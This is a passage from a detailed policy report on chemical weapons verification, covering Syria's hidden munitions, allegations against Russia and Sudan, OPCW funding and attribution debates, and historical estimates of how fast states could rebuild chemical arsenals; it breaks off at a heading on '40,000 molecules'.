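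Syria gave a more exact count, which Karabacak (2026) reported for the Turkish agency Anadolu, of 79 munitions: 54 aerial bombs like those that hit Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those that hit Ghouta in 2013. The teams also found materials for making sarin, along with mixing and storage equipment. Syrian authorities detained 18 people with alleged links to the programme, including senior officers and former scientists.

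The munitions appear to have been empty. When Syria amended its declaration in June, it listed "empty chemical munitions", according to Nakamitsu's briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting. The American delegate at that meeting also described the M4000 bombs and the Volcano rockets, the type used at Ghouta, as empty. The Executive Council approved a destruction plan for Category 3 weapons, the category in which the convention puts unfilled munitions. Assad's government still broke the treaty by hiding the munitions, but they could not be used in a gas attack without agent and the equipment to fill them.

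Syria also declared a chemical used to make nerve agents, one more production facility, and two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. In August OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. By Syria's count, 12 bombs and the 25 surface-to-surface munitions remained.

In June, Russia told the Security Council to treat the discoveries with caution, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Its delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame. By September, Russia was praising Syria's cooperation and blaming OPCW staff for ten years of delay, which it attributed to politics. This account does not fit the record well, because the staff had spent those years asking Assad's government to declare what it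 held, and the new government declared previously undeclared weapons within 18 months of taking over.

The May discovery confirmed what the investigators had worked out from fragments. In 2020 they had identified the bomb used at Ltamenah as an M4000, and six years later Syrian and OPCW teams found a store of similar bombs. Arias had explained the reasoning in 2024, saying that a state cannot use chemical weapons unless it possesses them. For a decade inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was incomplete, prove that chemical attacks had happened and name the attackers, but they could not find the hidden weapons. They found them only after the government changed, and even with the new government's help it took more than a year.

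The government changed through a war, not through any penalty under the convention. Inspectors had the legal right to visit those sites throughout, but after 2024 they gained the help of people who knew where the weapons were and officials who would drive them there.

### Rights restored with most issues open

The 2021 decision tied the return of Syria's rights to completing all three measures the Executive Council had demanded. Syria had completed none of them by 2026, so the members restored its rights under a looser condition. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the Conference adopted in November 2025, let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of "any progress made" and stated that this set no precedent. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. DW reported that the Council cited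 a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues were still unresolved ten days before the decision. He regards the decision as recognising Syria's cooperation, not certifying that its declaration is complete. The members were probably right, since keeping the penalty would have punished the people who were opening the sites. But a future violator can now argue for the same leniency after partial cooperation, whatever the members said about precedent.

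In October 2025 they had also relaxed the procedure for destroying what inspectors find. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) allows faster destruction in exceptional cases, which lowers the risk of theft. The OPCW is still working out how to do this without destroying evidence for criminal trials, such as the first court hearing on chemical weapons use that Syria is preparing.

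On 24 November 2026, Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, told the members that earlier that month a team had found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA. She reported no further munitions. The day before, Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, had announced the destruction of a first chemical rocket under OPCW verification, as Shatta (2026) reported for SANA in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. In that account he gave the members no date for the destruction, and Dallafior mentioned only the 42 bombs from August. Al-Saleh also said that Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

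The Syrian delegation asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and end the special measures against Syria, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. China has also urged the Security Council to close the file quickly. France replied, in effect, that the discoveries had only begun to reveal the extent of the hidden programme.

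A shortage of money may be the first thing to slow the work. In September, the United States told the Security Council that a trust fund for Syrian missions had enough to cover expected costs for 2026 and 2027. But Dallafior warned in October that the OPCW's cash shortage could force it to cut core activities, including deployments to Syria, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

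Nobody has yet accounted for the large quantities of agent involved in the 19 open issues. The agent may have been used in attacks, leaked from barrels or never been made, or it may be at a suspected site that inspectors have not reached. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he does not expect his country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

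## What happens when a powerful state is accused, or a state stays outside?

Syria avoided binding United Nations penalties because Russia vetoed them. Russia can also veto penalties against itself, because it is one of the Security Council's five permanent members, along with Britain, China, France and the United States. Other members of the convention accuse Russia of poisoning people in 2018, 2020 and 2024 and of using toxic chemicals throughout its war in Ukraine.

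### The steps open to an accuser

The accuser first makes a formal request for clarification, which the Executive Council passes to the accused state within 24 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for a group of experts to examine the matter, or for a special meeting of the Council. After 60 days without a solution, it can ask for a special session of the Conference, which needs the backing of a third of the members (65 states).

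Penalties need votes, and the rules differ from body to body.

| Step | Who decides | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Question another state | Any member | None |
| Tell a state to put things right by a deadline | Executive Council | 28 of its 41 members |
| Restrict or suspend a state's rights | Conference, normally after such a deadline has passed | Two-thirds of those voting for or against |
| Recommend joint measures, such as sanctions, to all members | Conference | Two-thirds of those voting for or against |
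| Order sanctions or authorise force | UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against |

No state has a veto in The Hague. The convention doesn't let members expel a violator, and an expelled state would be free of inspections anyway. In the gravest cases, the Executive Council or the Conference can take the matter to the UN Security Council and to the General Assembly, which can only recommend action. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. Russia could therefore lawfully veto sanctions against itself.

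With Syria, members went as far as suspending its rights. With Russia, they have not got beyond questions and accusations.

### Two Novichok poisonings

The attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018 also poisoned his daughter and a police officer, and all three survived. That summer a local man found a counterfeit perfume bottle containing the nerve agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. British prosecutors charged three men, whom the authorities identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Two of them said on Russian television that they had visited Salisbury to see its cathedral. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the operation.

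Russia denies any part in it. In April 2018, Russia asked the Executive Council to support a joint investigation with Britain, but the proposal received 6 votes in favour, with 15 against and 17 abstentions.

Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020 and was soon in a Berlin hospital. At Germany's request, OPCW experts took blood and urine samples from him. The OPCW web page *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny* records that OPCW-approved laboratories found traces of a nerve agent similar in structure to the Novichok agents that members had added to Schedule 1. The agent used on Navalny was not itself on the list.

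According to the research institute SIPRI, Russia did not accept that anyone had used a Novichok agent on its territory, and complained that Germany, France and Sweden had not cooperated with its requests for legal assistance. TASS's *OPCW Technical Secretariat turns into West's tool in Navalny case* reported that Russia's UN envoy had already accused OPCW staff of becoming a Western tool. Roul (2021), an Indian security analyst, noted that Russia refused to use the convention's consultation procedure to settle the allegations.

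In both cases OPCW staff collected samples themselves, so their chemical findings are hard to dispute, but they did not say who was responsible. That part of the case against Russia comes from police work, intelligence and journalists who traced the movements of Russian security officers.

### The toxin in Navalny's body

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024, and Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later, the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026) announced that the five governments' analyses of samples from him had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine. The governments noted that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia and that Navalny died in Russian custody. They were less certain about the cause of death, calling poisoning "highly likely".

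The five countries reported Russia to the OPCW, according to Michigan Public (2026). Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, answered with a formal note that rejected "absurd insinuations" and offered a discussion among experts, as quoted in Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note to chemical weapons* (2026).

The evidence is less independent than in 2020, because the accusing governments did the laboratory work and OPCW experts did not take the samples from a living patient. But if the toxin finding is right, it is hard to see who other than the Russian state could have poisoned a man in a Russian prison. The case also exposed a gap in the OPCW's laboratory system, which it had built around synthetic agents. In its first trial test on biological toxins, 23 of 28 laboratories got full marks. In October 2026 the Executive Council agreed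 to strengthen this work, and Britain had backed a proposal for a dedicated network of laboratories.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping tear gas grenades from drones to force its soldiers out of trenches and buildings and then fire on them. Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents since 2022, with soldiers needing medical care in 3,000 of them, according to the Associated Press report *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). These figures come from one side in the war. Dutch and German intelligence services separately concluded in July 2025 that Russia was stepping up its use of chemical weapons.

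The OPCW has sent experts to help Ukraine identify chemicals from three incidents. Each time, two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in grenade and soil samples. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and OPCW staff checked documents, digital files and witness accounts to confirm that the chain of custody was unbroken. The OPCW staff did not try to establish who had dropped the grenades. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes a note in which the Technical Secretariat said its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

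Russia's mission objected that all the samples came from the Ukrainian side, that technical assistance gives OPCW staff no right to investigate, and that the staff had ignored Russian complaints (TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). The objection about samples is partly fair, but no neutral party collects evidence in a trench under fire, and chain-of-custody checks are the usual remedy.

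Ukraine then became the first state to use a 2018 rule that lets the OPCW lend experts to a national investigation. It chose a single incident, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, and published its 79-page report on 17 November 2026. The evidence came in three parts:

- laboratory results showing CS in the grenade and in the soil next to it;
- a video from a pro-Russian channel on the messaging service Telegram, which investigators say shows a drone dropping the grenade;
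- a supply trail from a state-owned Russian arms factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front.

Two days later the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported that prosecutors had named the commander of Russia's 345th airborne assault regiment as a suspect. They allege that he ordered the use of CS grenades and that his men dropped at least seven between September 2024 and January 2025.

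The Secretariat confirmed that Ukraine's procedures for collecting, documenting and preserving evidence met OPCW standards, but this is not an OPCW finding that Russia carried out the attack. Tarabrin dismissed the report in TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a fake Telegram channel that no longer exists and on photocopies of unverifiable origin. The video alone would be weak evidence. The supply trail is stronger because it can be checked against markings on the grenade and against other grenades from the front, and Russia could answer it by opening its own records.

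Britain and the United States have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil. It is on Schedule 3 and much more dangerous than CS. The three OPCW reports found only CS, so there is less public evidence for chloropicrin. Russia makes the same charge against Ukraine. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, reported Tarabrin's claim that Ukrainian forces fired munitions containing chloropicrin in the Donetsk region in January and April 2026. Russia made its own request for OPCW technical assistance in July 2025, but that November Russia and the OPCW were still discussing technical and legal questions, including guarantees for the team.

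### Was Russia's declaration complete?

The Salisbury attack came less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. Either someone in Russia had kept some Novichok agent, or someone made it later. In both cases Russia held a chemical weapon in breach of the treaty, and if the agent dated from before the declaration, Russia should have declared it.

An assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison, which a small laboratory could make, so the poisonings don't show that Russia has a hidden arsenal. Roul writes that the two Novichok cases raise doubts about Russia's remaining stocks, and the evidence supports little more than that. Epibatidine is even weaker evidence of an arsenal, since a laboratory can also synthesise it in small amounts. The grenades in Ukraine are not evidence about the declared stockpile, because states declare riot control agents separately. In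 OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Fernando Arias pointed out that his staff do not regularly inspect these holdings and so cannot verify that states keep them for police use.

The poisonings suggest that Russia kept the skills and at least a small, secret means of production or storage. Inspectors cannot resolve the question by re-counting weapons Russia has already destroyed, and no member has asked for a challenge inspection.

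### Who may name the culprit?

OPCW investigators named Syrian forces as users of chemical weapons, but the organisation has no general power to attribute attacks elsewhere. Arias explained why in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Members voted in June 2018 to set up attribution for Syria, and paragraph 10 of their decision explicitly instructed the Secretariat to do this. In paragraph 19 they said that independent investigations would have "added value" for attributing all chemical attacks, but did not instruct the Secretariat to carry them out. Paragraph 20 allows the expert help that Ukraine used. Arias recalled that a universal power was "out of the question" in 2018, and argued that members must decide on any new team case by case.

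Britain disagreed, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, endorsed calls for the Secretariat to name those responsible in Ukraine under its existing mandates. Arias's argument is stronger, since members who wanted a general power could have used the wording they used for Syria. By November 2026 Britain was asking other members to support OPCW identification as the "next step", which is closer to his view. Thirty-four countries and the EU made a similar appeal on 25 November, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*.

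A new mandate would need two-thirds of the votes cast. If the 46 states that backed Russia in the latest Executive Council election all opposed it, supporters would need 92 votes. That looks possible, since Poland won 117 in the same election. But voting for a Council member is a smaller commitment than authorising an investigation of Russia.

Opponents can repeat the legal objection that Russia raised in 2018. Some states may also fear that staff who name culprits will lose the trust they need for ordinary inspections. Russia's conduct weakens this practical objection, because the inspectors' restraint has not won its trust. Russia told the Security Council in June 2025 that the OPCW had committed "direct forgery" over Douma, and it attacks technical reports on Ukraine that name no culprit.

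Attribution would give members a finding from investigators who answer to all of them, so they could debate a formal demand to Russia without relying on a report by the country it invaded. It would not compel Russia to do anything, and in Syria it did not stop the government from hiding weapons.

### What Russia has paid

More than 20 governments expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury. Britain sanctioned Russian security service operatives over the 2020 poisoning, and in July 2025 it sanctioned two more Russian officials and an institution over Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian news site Slovo i Dilo (2026). The EU has extended its separate sanctions for chemical weapons use to 2031 (UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). These measures signal condemnation, but they are much smaller than the sanctions Russia faces for the invasion.

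The OPCW's members have also penalized Russia by keeping it off the Executive Council. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It failed again in 2024, then received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 on 24 November 2026, when Poland and Estonia took the seats (TASS, 2026). According to the UK government, most of Russia's own regional group opposed its candidacy in 2025.

Tarabrin complained that members were being prevented from choosing freely. He has a better argument in the treaty, which gives one of the five eastern European seats "as a rule" to the country with the region's most significant chemical industry, normally Russia. But "as a rule" allows exceptions, and repeated violations are a good reason for one.

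Russia lost status and inside influence more than power when it lost its seat on the Executive Council. One vote in 41 cannot block a decision, because blocking takes 14 members. Russia keeps its vote in the Conference and can still bring complaints.

### Sudan and the limits of a question

Sudan is a much weaker state, and its case has also moved slowly. The United States announced in May 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024 during its civil war, but did not publish its evidence at the time. Sudan denied it. Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, then asked Sudan for clarification through the Executive Council. Sudan replied, and the states began a dialogue under the Council's supervision.

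Arias told members that November that nobody had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and that his staff cannot open a case on their own initiative. A year later Britain was still asking Sudan to finish its national investigation, and a statement from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero cited reports of "more systematic use". The public evidence does not settle whether Sudan's army used chemical weapons. The convention is weak here because a government accused of gassing people on its own territory also controls access to the suspected sites, and only another state can press it further.

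### Four states outside

The convention cannot bind a state that has not joined. In February 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon after. Malaysian chemists identified the agent. The women said they thought they were in a television prank, and Malaysia freed both in 2019. Several North Korean suspects had flown out on the day of the killing. North Korea denied involvement, and the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2018.

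South Korea's defence ministry has estimated North Korea's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. Nobody has inspected it, so the estimate could be badly wrong. If the estimate is roughly right, the stockpile is two to four times the size of the one Syria declared. The UN Security Council ordered North Korea to give up all its weapons of mass destruction after its first nuclear test in 2006, but the order had no effect.

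Egypt has long refused to join the convention while Israel stays outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, citing the threat from neighbours that have not joined. Syria's accession in 2013 weakened that argument. As a signatory, Israel must still avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has no known chemical weapons and seems to have stayed outside more for administrative reasons than as a matter of policy.

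If one of these four states used chemical weapons, the UN Secretary-General could send investigators, as he did to Syria before it joined. Neither that power nor the treaty's trade restrictions would give inspectors access to a suspected stockpile.

### Late payments from the largest contributor

On 23 November, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the Conference that the pause in the OPCW's operational work from 1 December 2026 applies to every division, according to TASS. She added that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the unpaid dues of about 20 million euros didn't arrive very soon, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported.

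She did not name the main debtor, but The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) identifies it as the United States. According to the weapons expert Greg Koblentz, by October the US had paid only 20 percent of the 17 million euros it owed. That would leave about 13.6 million unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up its reserve of 8 million euros. The pause covers deployments to Syria and training for member states.

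Late payment had also emptied the reserve the previous October. Under the convention, a state loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions. A large contributor can therefore hold back most of a year's dues, enough to stop inspectors travelling, without losing its vote. Inspections depend on powerful states paying their dues as well as complying with the ban.

### A norm surviving or wearing away?

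Those who think the norm is surviving can point to how accused governments behave. Russia denies using chemical weapons rather than claiming a right to use them. It also accuses Ukraine of using them and takes its complaints to the OPCW, which would make little sense if its government thought the rule no longer mattered. Support for Russia in Executive Council elections has fallen as the evidence has grown. No army since Syria's is known to have used nerve agent on the scale of Ghouta.

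Those who see erosion point to how few consequences violators have faced. *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost of Impunity*, a 2026 policy brief from FDD, an advocacy think tank in Washington, makes this argument. FCDO warned in October 2026 that unchallenged violations would embolden others, and linked them to the growing number of allegations worldwide. That link is plausible but hard to prove, since more allegations may also reflect more wars and better reporting. The killing of the defector Alexander Litvinenko also complicates FDD's argument. A British inquiry found that Russian agents poisoned him with radioactive polonium in 2006, so Russia was willing to poison its opponents long before the weak response to Salisbury could have encouraged it.

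The argument that the convention is eroding is strongest for tear gas. CS grenades are cheap and useful in trench warfare. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, Russian troops have used them thousands of times, and other armies can see that the OPCW has imposed no formal penalty. Chemical warfare in the First World War began with irritants, which French troops used in 1914, months before Germany released chlorine at Ypres. The drafters banned tear gas in war partly to prevent that kind of escalation. The rule against mass poisoning still seems to hold for most governments, but the tear gas rule is losing force.

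## How quickly could a state rebuild chemical weapons from its civilian industry?

Published estimates for Iraq suggest that a state with experienced chemists could make mustard agent in quantity within three to six months, and nerve agent within about two years. A usable arsenal takes longer, because an army also needs munitions, storage and trained troops, and the chemical industry supplies little of that.

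### From a chemical plant to an arsenal

| Stage | What an army needs | What civilian industry supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tonnes of toxic chemical, pure enough to use | Most of it: ingredients, equipment, chemists and engineers |
| Munitions | Shells, bombs or rockets that release the agent, and machines to fill them | Little; makers of conventional arms are the nearest source |
| Storage | Agent that keeps for years, in depots that do not leak | Tanks and handling skills, but no experience of keeping agent usable |
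| Troops | Soldiers who can fire the weapons and survive on contaminated ground | Some protective clothing and medicine, but no training |

A large chemical industry therefore shortens the first stage much more than the others. The United States had almost no war gas when it entered the First World War in April 1917. By the summer of 1918 its new complex at Edgewood, Maryland, was producing several gases, but American gunners still fired mostly French gas shells until the armistice.

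Both sides of the American debate over the convention accepted that a state needs more than chemical agent to have a usable arsenal. A senator speaking for the treaty (Congressional Record, 1997) quoted testimony from one of its critics, the former Pentagon official Richard Perle, that possessing lethal chemicals is not in itself a military capability. General John Shalikashvili, then America's most senior officer, made the same point and added that other governments could watch for each of the later steps needed to build that capability. Preparing munitions or training troops to use them violates the convention even if inspectors never find any agent.

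### Iraq's imported programme

Iraq built its chemical arsenal with equipment and ingredients it mostly could not make itself. According to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), the army's chemical corps opened a laboratory near Baghdad in 1971 and made agent in gram and kilogram quantities. By the end of 1974, an institute under the security services was trying to make tens of kilograms. The institute began building four plants in the desert near Samarra in 1975, but construction stopped in 1978 when the institute closed.

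The war with Iran revived the project. Iraq set up a large-scale programme in 1981, when it faced defeat by a much bigger army, and by the end of 1984 it had made hundreds of tons of agent and delivered several thousand filled munitions. *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program*, an annex to the findings of the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, dates the period from concept to first mustard production to 1978–1981. Reaching production therefore took three years from the start of the project, or ten from the first laboratory. The laboratory years matter because the people who later ran the plants trained during them.

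More than 200 foreign suppliers provided critical technology, equipment and materials for Iraq's banned weapons programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, according to a compendium by UNMOVIC, the United Nations inspection body. In 1994 Iraq declared 17,657 tons of traceable imported precursors, according to CBW Events. That is more than four tons for every ton of agent it admitted making, whether the agent total is the 4,340.5 tons in the 1994 declaration or the roughly 3,850 tons in a later United Nations overview. Exporting governments could have noticed purchases this large if they had been comparing records.

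Iraq took shortcuts in the later stages. It adapted conventional bombs, shells and rockets, put about 3,300 tons of agent into some 130,000 munitions, and gave them to regular combat units instead of creating special ones. It never solved storage during the war, because its agent was too poor in quality to keep as a reserve. This mattered little while the army fired the weapons soon after they left the plant. A state preparing in peacetime could not rely on such quick use, since its agent would have to last until a war began.

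After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons and monitored its civilian plants. In 2001 Saddam Hussein asked how quickly Iraq could start making the weapons again. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Abdullah al Mullah Huwaysh, a detained official who had run much of the defence industry, recalled telling him that Iraq could make mustard almost immediately but that sarin and VX would take much longer.

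The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search team, was more cautious. It judged in 2004 that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard within three to six months at the time of the invasion. A former nerve agent expert told the team that Iraq could have made significant quantities of nerve agent within two years if it had imported the phosphorus-based ingredients. But the team found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy them in bulk, and it found no plant set up to make agent.

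These are the best published figures for reconstitution, but they have two weaknesses. They rest on interviews with prisoners and scientists who had reasons to please or mislead their questioners. They also describe Iraq, which had a damaged industry but recent experience of making chemical weapons. A large industrial state would have better equipment, but few of its chemists would ever have made a nerve agent at scale. Equipment probably matters more for making mustard, and experience matters more for making nerve agents.

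### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands. The cult had university-trained scientists, a lot of money and its own land, and it put up a building where it planned to make about 70 tonnes of sarin. Iraq's programme, at its average rate of roughly 32 tons a month, produced that weight of chemical agents in a little over two months.

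The plant never worked as planned. Aum made sarin only in small batches, and what it used in Tokyo was impure. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with insiders to study the cult's difficulties in making chemical and biological agents. At the report's launch, recorded in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's record fits this contrast. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that its chemical attacks succeeded and its biological programme failed.

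A well-funded private group could therefore make enough nerve agent to murder people in a city, but it could not move from laboratory to industrial production in the time it had. A government could give the same chemists years to work, an army's munitions and protection from the police, none of which Aum had. Aum's difficulties are therefore better evidence about terrorists than about states.

Investigators detected sarin early enough for the police to prevent the subway attack, but the police acted too late. On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of it near the cult's compound. The attack came eleven weeks later, and the big police raid two days after that.

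### "Effective verification" in the US Senate

The Senate debated the convention in 1996 and 1997 largely in terms of "effective verification". A supporter's speech in the Congressional Record (1996) defined this as the United States being able to detect any militarily significant violation and respond before it harmed national security. The phrase came from nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union, where analysts could count missile silos and submarines. Nobody can count a chemical arsenal that way, so senators disagreed about how much cheating mattered and how soon the United States had to know about it.

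Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the treaty, drafted a resolution that attached 33 conditions to ratification, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). The last condition would have kept the United States out until the president certified that the intelligence agencies had a high degree of confidence in detecting, within a year, the production or storage of one metric ton of chemical agent.

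Critics had good evidence that intelligence agencies could not reliably detect violations. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, who had told senators that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, "especially on a small scale". It also argued that the ban was unenforceable because enforcement depended on the Security Council imposing penalties severe enough to change an outlaw state's behaviour. The Helms resolution also included a finding that the convention would not have prevented the Tokyo attack.

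Supporters replied with the quantities that armies had used or would need:

- Iran and Iraq used tens of tons a month against each other, and it did not change the course of their war.
- Studies for the Defense Department found that seriously disrupting American logistics in a war would take several hundred to a thousand tons.
- The United States itself held about 30,000 tons.

By those measures, one ton was far too low a threshold. The Helms condition was also odd as a legal test, because it would have required near-certain detection of an amount that a state may lawfully own. The convention lets every member hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

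Shalikashvili accepted that a single ton could have a real political impact, especially in a terrorist attack on unprotected people. But he declined to name a militarily significant amount, calling it "totally scenario dependent" because it varies with the weather, the terrain, the agent and the enemy's protective equipment. He was right that it depends on these things, but supporters were still claiming high confidence that they could detect significant cheating, and nobody could check that claim without knowing how much was significant.

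The better argument for the treaty was that the United States had to watch for foreign chemical weapons whether it joined or not. Under the treaty, secret production would be a violation, trade declarations would expose unusual purchases, and inspections would add to a cheat's risk of being caught. Woolsey himself made this case in the Washington Post with David Kay, who had led inspections in Iraq, and Ronald Lehman, a former arms control official. They wrote that inspections could make a weapons programme slower, more expensive and less effective. Woolsey's two positions are consistent because verification can miss a small programme and still hold back a large one.

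The senators removed the one-ton condition along with four others and approved ratification on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

### Two ways for a ban to hold

The Senate's standard compares lengths of time. Suppose a state starts to cheat today. T_d is the time until other governments are convinced of it, T_r is the further time they need to stop the programme or make it useless, and T_b is the state's breakout time, from its first step to a usable weapon. The ban holds if the others finish first:

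T_d + T_r < T_b

This can be called the speed condition. A response counts even if it destroys nothing, as when gas masks and suits for soldiers leave the new weapon with little effect.

A ban can fail the speed condition and still hold, because a state that could win the race may see no point in running it. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that others catch and punish the cheat, C the cost of that punishment, and K what the programme costs in any case. Cheating does not pay if

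G < p × C + K

This is the cost condition. A ban holds despite states' latent capacity if either condition is met. The speed condition depends on inspectors, intelligence agencies and how fast governments act, while the cost condition depends more on how useful the weapon is and how much a state has to lose.

### Working it through for Iraq

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how long detection and response would take for a country like Iraq in 2003, treated as if it were a member of the convention. The estimate uses twelve months for detection, which is Helms's standard and one the agencies would not promise to meet for small programmes. The response is assumed to be a challenge inspection at its slowest, with 120 hours before entry and 84 hours inside, followed by the 90-day deadline that the Executive Council gave Syria in 2020. That adds 98.5 days, or 3.2 months, for a total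 of about 15.2 months.

| Route to a weapon | Breakout time | Result against 15.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard in large quantities (Iraq Survey Group) | 3–6 months | Cheat finishes 9–12 months ahead |
| Nerve agent in significant quantities (expert quoted by Iraq Survey Group) | Up to 24 months | Others finish up to 9 months ahead |
| Hundreds of tons of agent and several thousand filled munitions (Iraq from 1981 to the end of 1984) | 36–48 months | Others finish 21–33 months ahead |

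Mustard leaves far too little time for detection and response. If a state could rebuild a mustard arsenal in six months, other governments would have to be convinced before the end of the third month that it was doing so. If rebuilding took three months, even instant detection would be too late, because the response alone takes longer.

But the mustard and nerve agent rows cover only production. If filling munitions and training troops added a year, breakout for mustard would take 15 to 18 months and the race would be close to even. Whether mustard meets the speed condition therefore depends on the stages that civilian industry does not supply. A state with hidden chemical munitions, as Syria had, would already have done much of that work.

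The time needed also depends on how much agent a state wants. At Iraq's average of 32 tons a month, 300 tons would take about nine months and 1,000 tons about 31 months. A state would probably run out of time before it made enough to disrupt an American campaign, but not before it made enough to terrorise an unprotected town.

In practice, detection has taken longer than twelve months, and responses have taken longer still. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had wider powers than the OPCW normally has, yet they needed until 1995 to show that Iraq had done far more than laboratory research on VX. They did so by combining purchase records, documents, interviews with scientists, defectors' accounts, suppliers' information and samples. In Syria, OPCW staff were questioning the declaration within a year, but members took until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights, and the suspension did not stop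 the programme. If the response time in the calculation is seven years, every row of the table fails.

Acting sooner risks acting on a mistake, as the United States did in 2003 when it believed that Iraq might hold up to 500 tons of chemical agent. Inspections can clear a suspected state as well as find violations, which is a good reason to send inspectors before taking stronger action.

Since the speed condition often fails, deterrence depends mostly on the cost condition. If the chance of being caught and punished is 20 percent, the punishment must be more than five times the gain to deter a state, leaving aside what the programme costs. Deterrence was weaker still in Syria's case, because Syria was caught and the formal penalty was trivial.

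The ban survives elsewhere mainly because the gain from cheating looks small. The Defense Department told senators that chemical munitions were overrated as offensive weapons and unnecessary for deterrence, which helps explain why governments accepted the remaining risk. Iraq, however, told inspectors that its chemical weapons had achieved their main purpose and significantly affected the outcome of its war with Iran, whereas the figures that supporters presented to the Senate were based on the assumption that they had not. Iraq had an interest in praising its own programme, but its account is plausible because Iranian infantry was often badly protected. A state has more to gain from cheating when its enemy is poorly equipped.

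### Smaller plants and automated laboratories

Chemical firms increasingly use plants that can switch between products, and some use small reactors that run continuously instead of making one batch at a time. Both weaken the link between a plant's size and how much it could produce in a year. The negotiators saw part of this problem, because the convention limits the size of vessels at a state's single small-scale facility and bars continuous production lines there. Elsewhere, inspectors will have to rely more on records of the materials entering a plant and the products leaving it, since a small reactor needs as much raw material per tonne of product as a large one.

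OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by an expert group of its Scientific Advisory Board, describes the same trend in laboratories. Automated laboratories, in which software plans experiments and machines carry them out, are still most common in advanced research, but the equipment is becoming modular, commercially available and easy to run remotely. The experts warn that less dependence on human skill could change the traditional signs of weapons work. Governments have usually watched for certain specialists, purchases and buildings, and an automated laboratory might need fewer of them.

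### The 40,000 molecules

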